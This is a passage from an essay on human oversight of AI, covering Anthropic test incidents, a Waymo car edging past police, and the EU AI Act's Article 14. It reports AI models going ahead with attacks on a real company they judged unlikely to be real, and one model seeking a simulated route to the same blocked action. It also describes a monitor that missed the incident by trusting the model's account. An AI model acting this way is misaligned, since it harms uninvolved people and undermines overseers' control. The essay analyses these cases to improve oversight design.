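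Anthropic replayed part of the incident and asked how likely the target was to be real. Mythos 5 answered 5 per cent, then lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent when asked why it was going ahead anyway. Even a 5 per cent chance of attacking an uninvolved company seems too high when only a test exercise is at stake.

Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise, partly because the company shared the fictional target's name. When Anthropic replayed the incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

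The people running the tests knew no more about the connection than the models did. They had apparently failed to notice it, and the assurance in the instructions was false. A system that accepts a mistaken order to stop usually loses little, but one that accepts a mistaken assurance that nobody can get hurt may harm people who never agreed to take part. The arguments for accepting interruption therefore do not imply that a system should believe whatever its overseers say about its surroundings.

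Anthropic also tested what would have stopped Mythos 5. Subtle signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to say so, but did not clearly change what it did. A plain statement that the target was live on the public internet always stopped it from continuing on its original route, though in 22 per cent of the replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder to leave anything outside the task alone stopped it 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the most recent message, but only 40 per cent when the model had taken three more turns since.

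### The driverless car and the highway patrol

On 6 November 2026, police officers in California knew more than the driverless car they had to stop. Potter reports in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* that the highway patrol was holding back traffic on Interstate 280 while debris was cleared from the road. A Waymo car approached the stopped traffic and edged towards a gap near the patrol cars. Officers moved their cars to close the gap, and the Waymo went back into line.

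The officers knew why the traffic had stopped. The Waymo presumably lacked that information but did not need it. Police rarely hold back a whole freeway for nothing, so the patrol cars and stopped traffic were good evidence of a hazard ahead, perhaps with people on the road. The gap showed only that there was room to drive through. Either the car's software recognised the patrol cars and gave them too little weight, or it failed to recognise them, in which case a better rule about deferring to police would not have helped.

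The officers had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident, so they used their cars to communicate. Blocking the Waymo car was like knocking the resident's gun aside, because it did no harm and the officers could let it go once the road was clear.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles also restricted Waymo's cars from the state's freeways from 11 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that it did so mainly because the cars had repeatedly entered active construction zones, and partly because of the incident with the highway patrol. Similar incidents in May had already led to restrictions and corrective measures. Unlike the officers on the freeway, the department could therefore rely on a record of where the cars' judgement was poor.

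### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for "high-risk" AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring, credit scoring, policing and courts. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

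- understand what the system can and cannot do, and watch for signs that something is wrong
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated outputs
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. The second check helps only if the two people do not make the same mistakes.

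These duties do not apply yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain products that EU safety law already regulates, such as lifts. Even then, Article 14 will not apply directly to driverless cars, which fall under separate vehicle rules, or to most coding agents, which are not high-risk.

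Article 14 requires that people be able to override a system but sets no standard for how often their overrides must be right. A court like the one Angelova and colleagues studied could presumably comply even if most of its judges did no better than if they had overruled the algorithm at random.

### Helping overseers to know more and do less damage

Overseers need to see the system's evidence as well as its conclusions. One of Anthropic's monitors read the models' reasoning but would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it accepted the model's claim that the environment was simulated. A person who read only the model's account could have made the same mistake. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch errors by reviewing finished outputs, so they need to supervise agents during the run. But nobody can watch everything, and Dissanayake and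 colleagues' results suggest that people check best when something visibly fails. Developers could therefore add more tests that fail visibly, and have a separate copy of the model flag anything in the raw evidence that contradicts the agent's account.

Overseers also need a way to tell the system what they know. If the engineer says only "stop", she conveys that she objects to the deletion but not why. If she says that one backup contains a hospital's only patient records, the system can also look for other backups like that one. Anthropic's replays suggest that such messages should be plain, and that developers should repeat them before each risky step rather than rely on the model to keep following them.

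Developers should then record how often overseers are wrong. Confidence and seniority are poor substitutes for such a record, as the programmers and judges show. Developers can plant known errors, as Dissanayake and colleagues did, to measure how many bad acts an overseer misses. They can also run the acts she stopped on a copy of the system, or review them when more facts are known, to measure how many were good. Given the stakes in the backup example, an overseer who missed 61 per cent of bad acts, as the programmers did, would still be worth deferring to if she wrongly stopped fewer than about 21 per cent of good ones.

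Developers can make an overseer's mistakes less harmful by letting her pause an act and resume it later. In the bail studies, a mistaken override could keep someone in jail for weeks, whereas a mistaken pause in deleting the backups does almost no harm. So an overseer may be accurate enough to have a pause button even if she is not accurate enough to make final decisions.

Stopping an AI system midway can itself be dangerous. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which sets out a framework for human oversight, lists the potential harm from an incorrect intervention as one of the factors that determine whether intervening is feasible. Cutting the power to a driverless car could leave it stationary in a fast lane, so the car should pull over first. A system that is moving patient records should finish or undo the current transfer, and one that controls oxygen should stay at the last safe setting while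 a nurse takes over.

This is why Article 14's reference to a "safe state" matters. The system's designers should decide in advance what that state is and how long the system may take to reach it, and should tell overseers what the stop button will do. If a system with biased reasoning could decide for itself when stopping was too dangerous, it might always find a reason to carry on.
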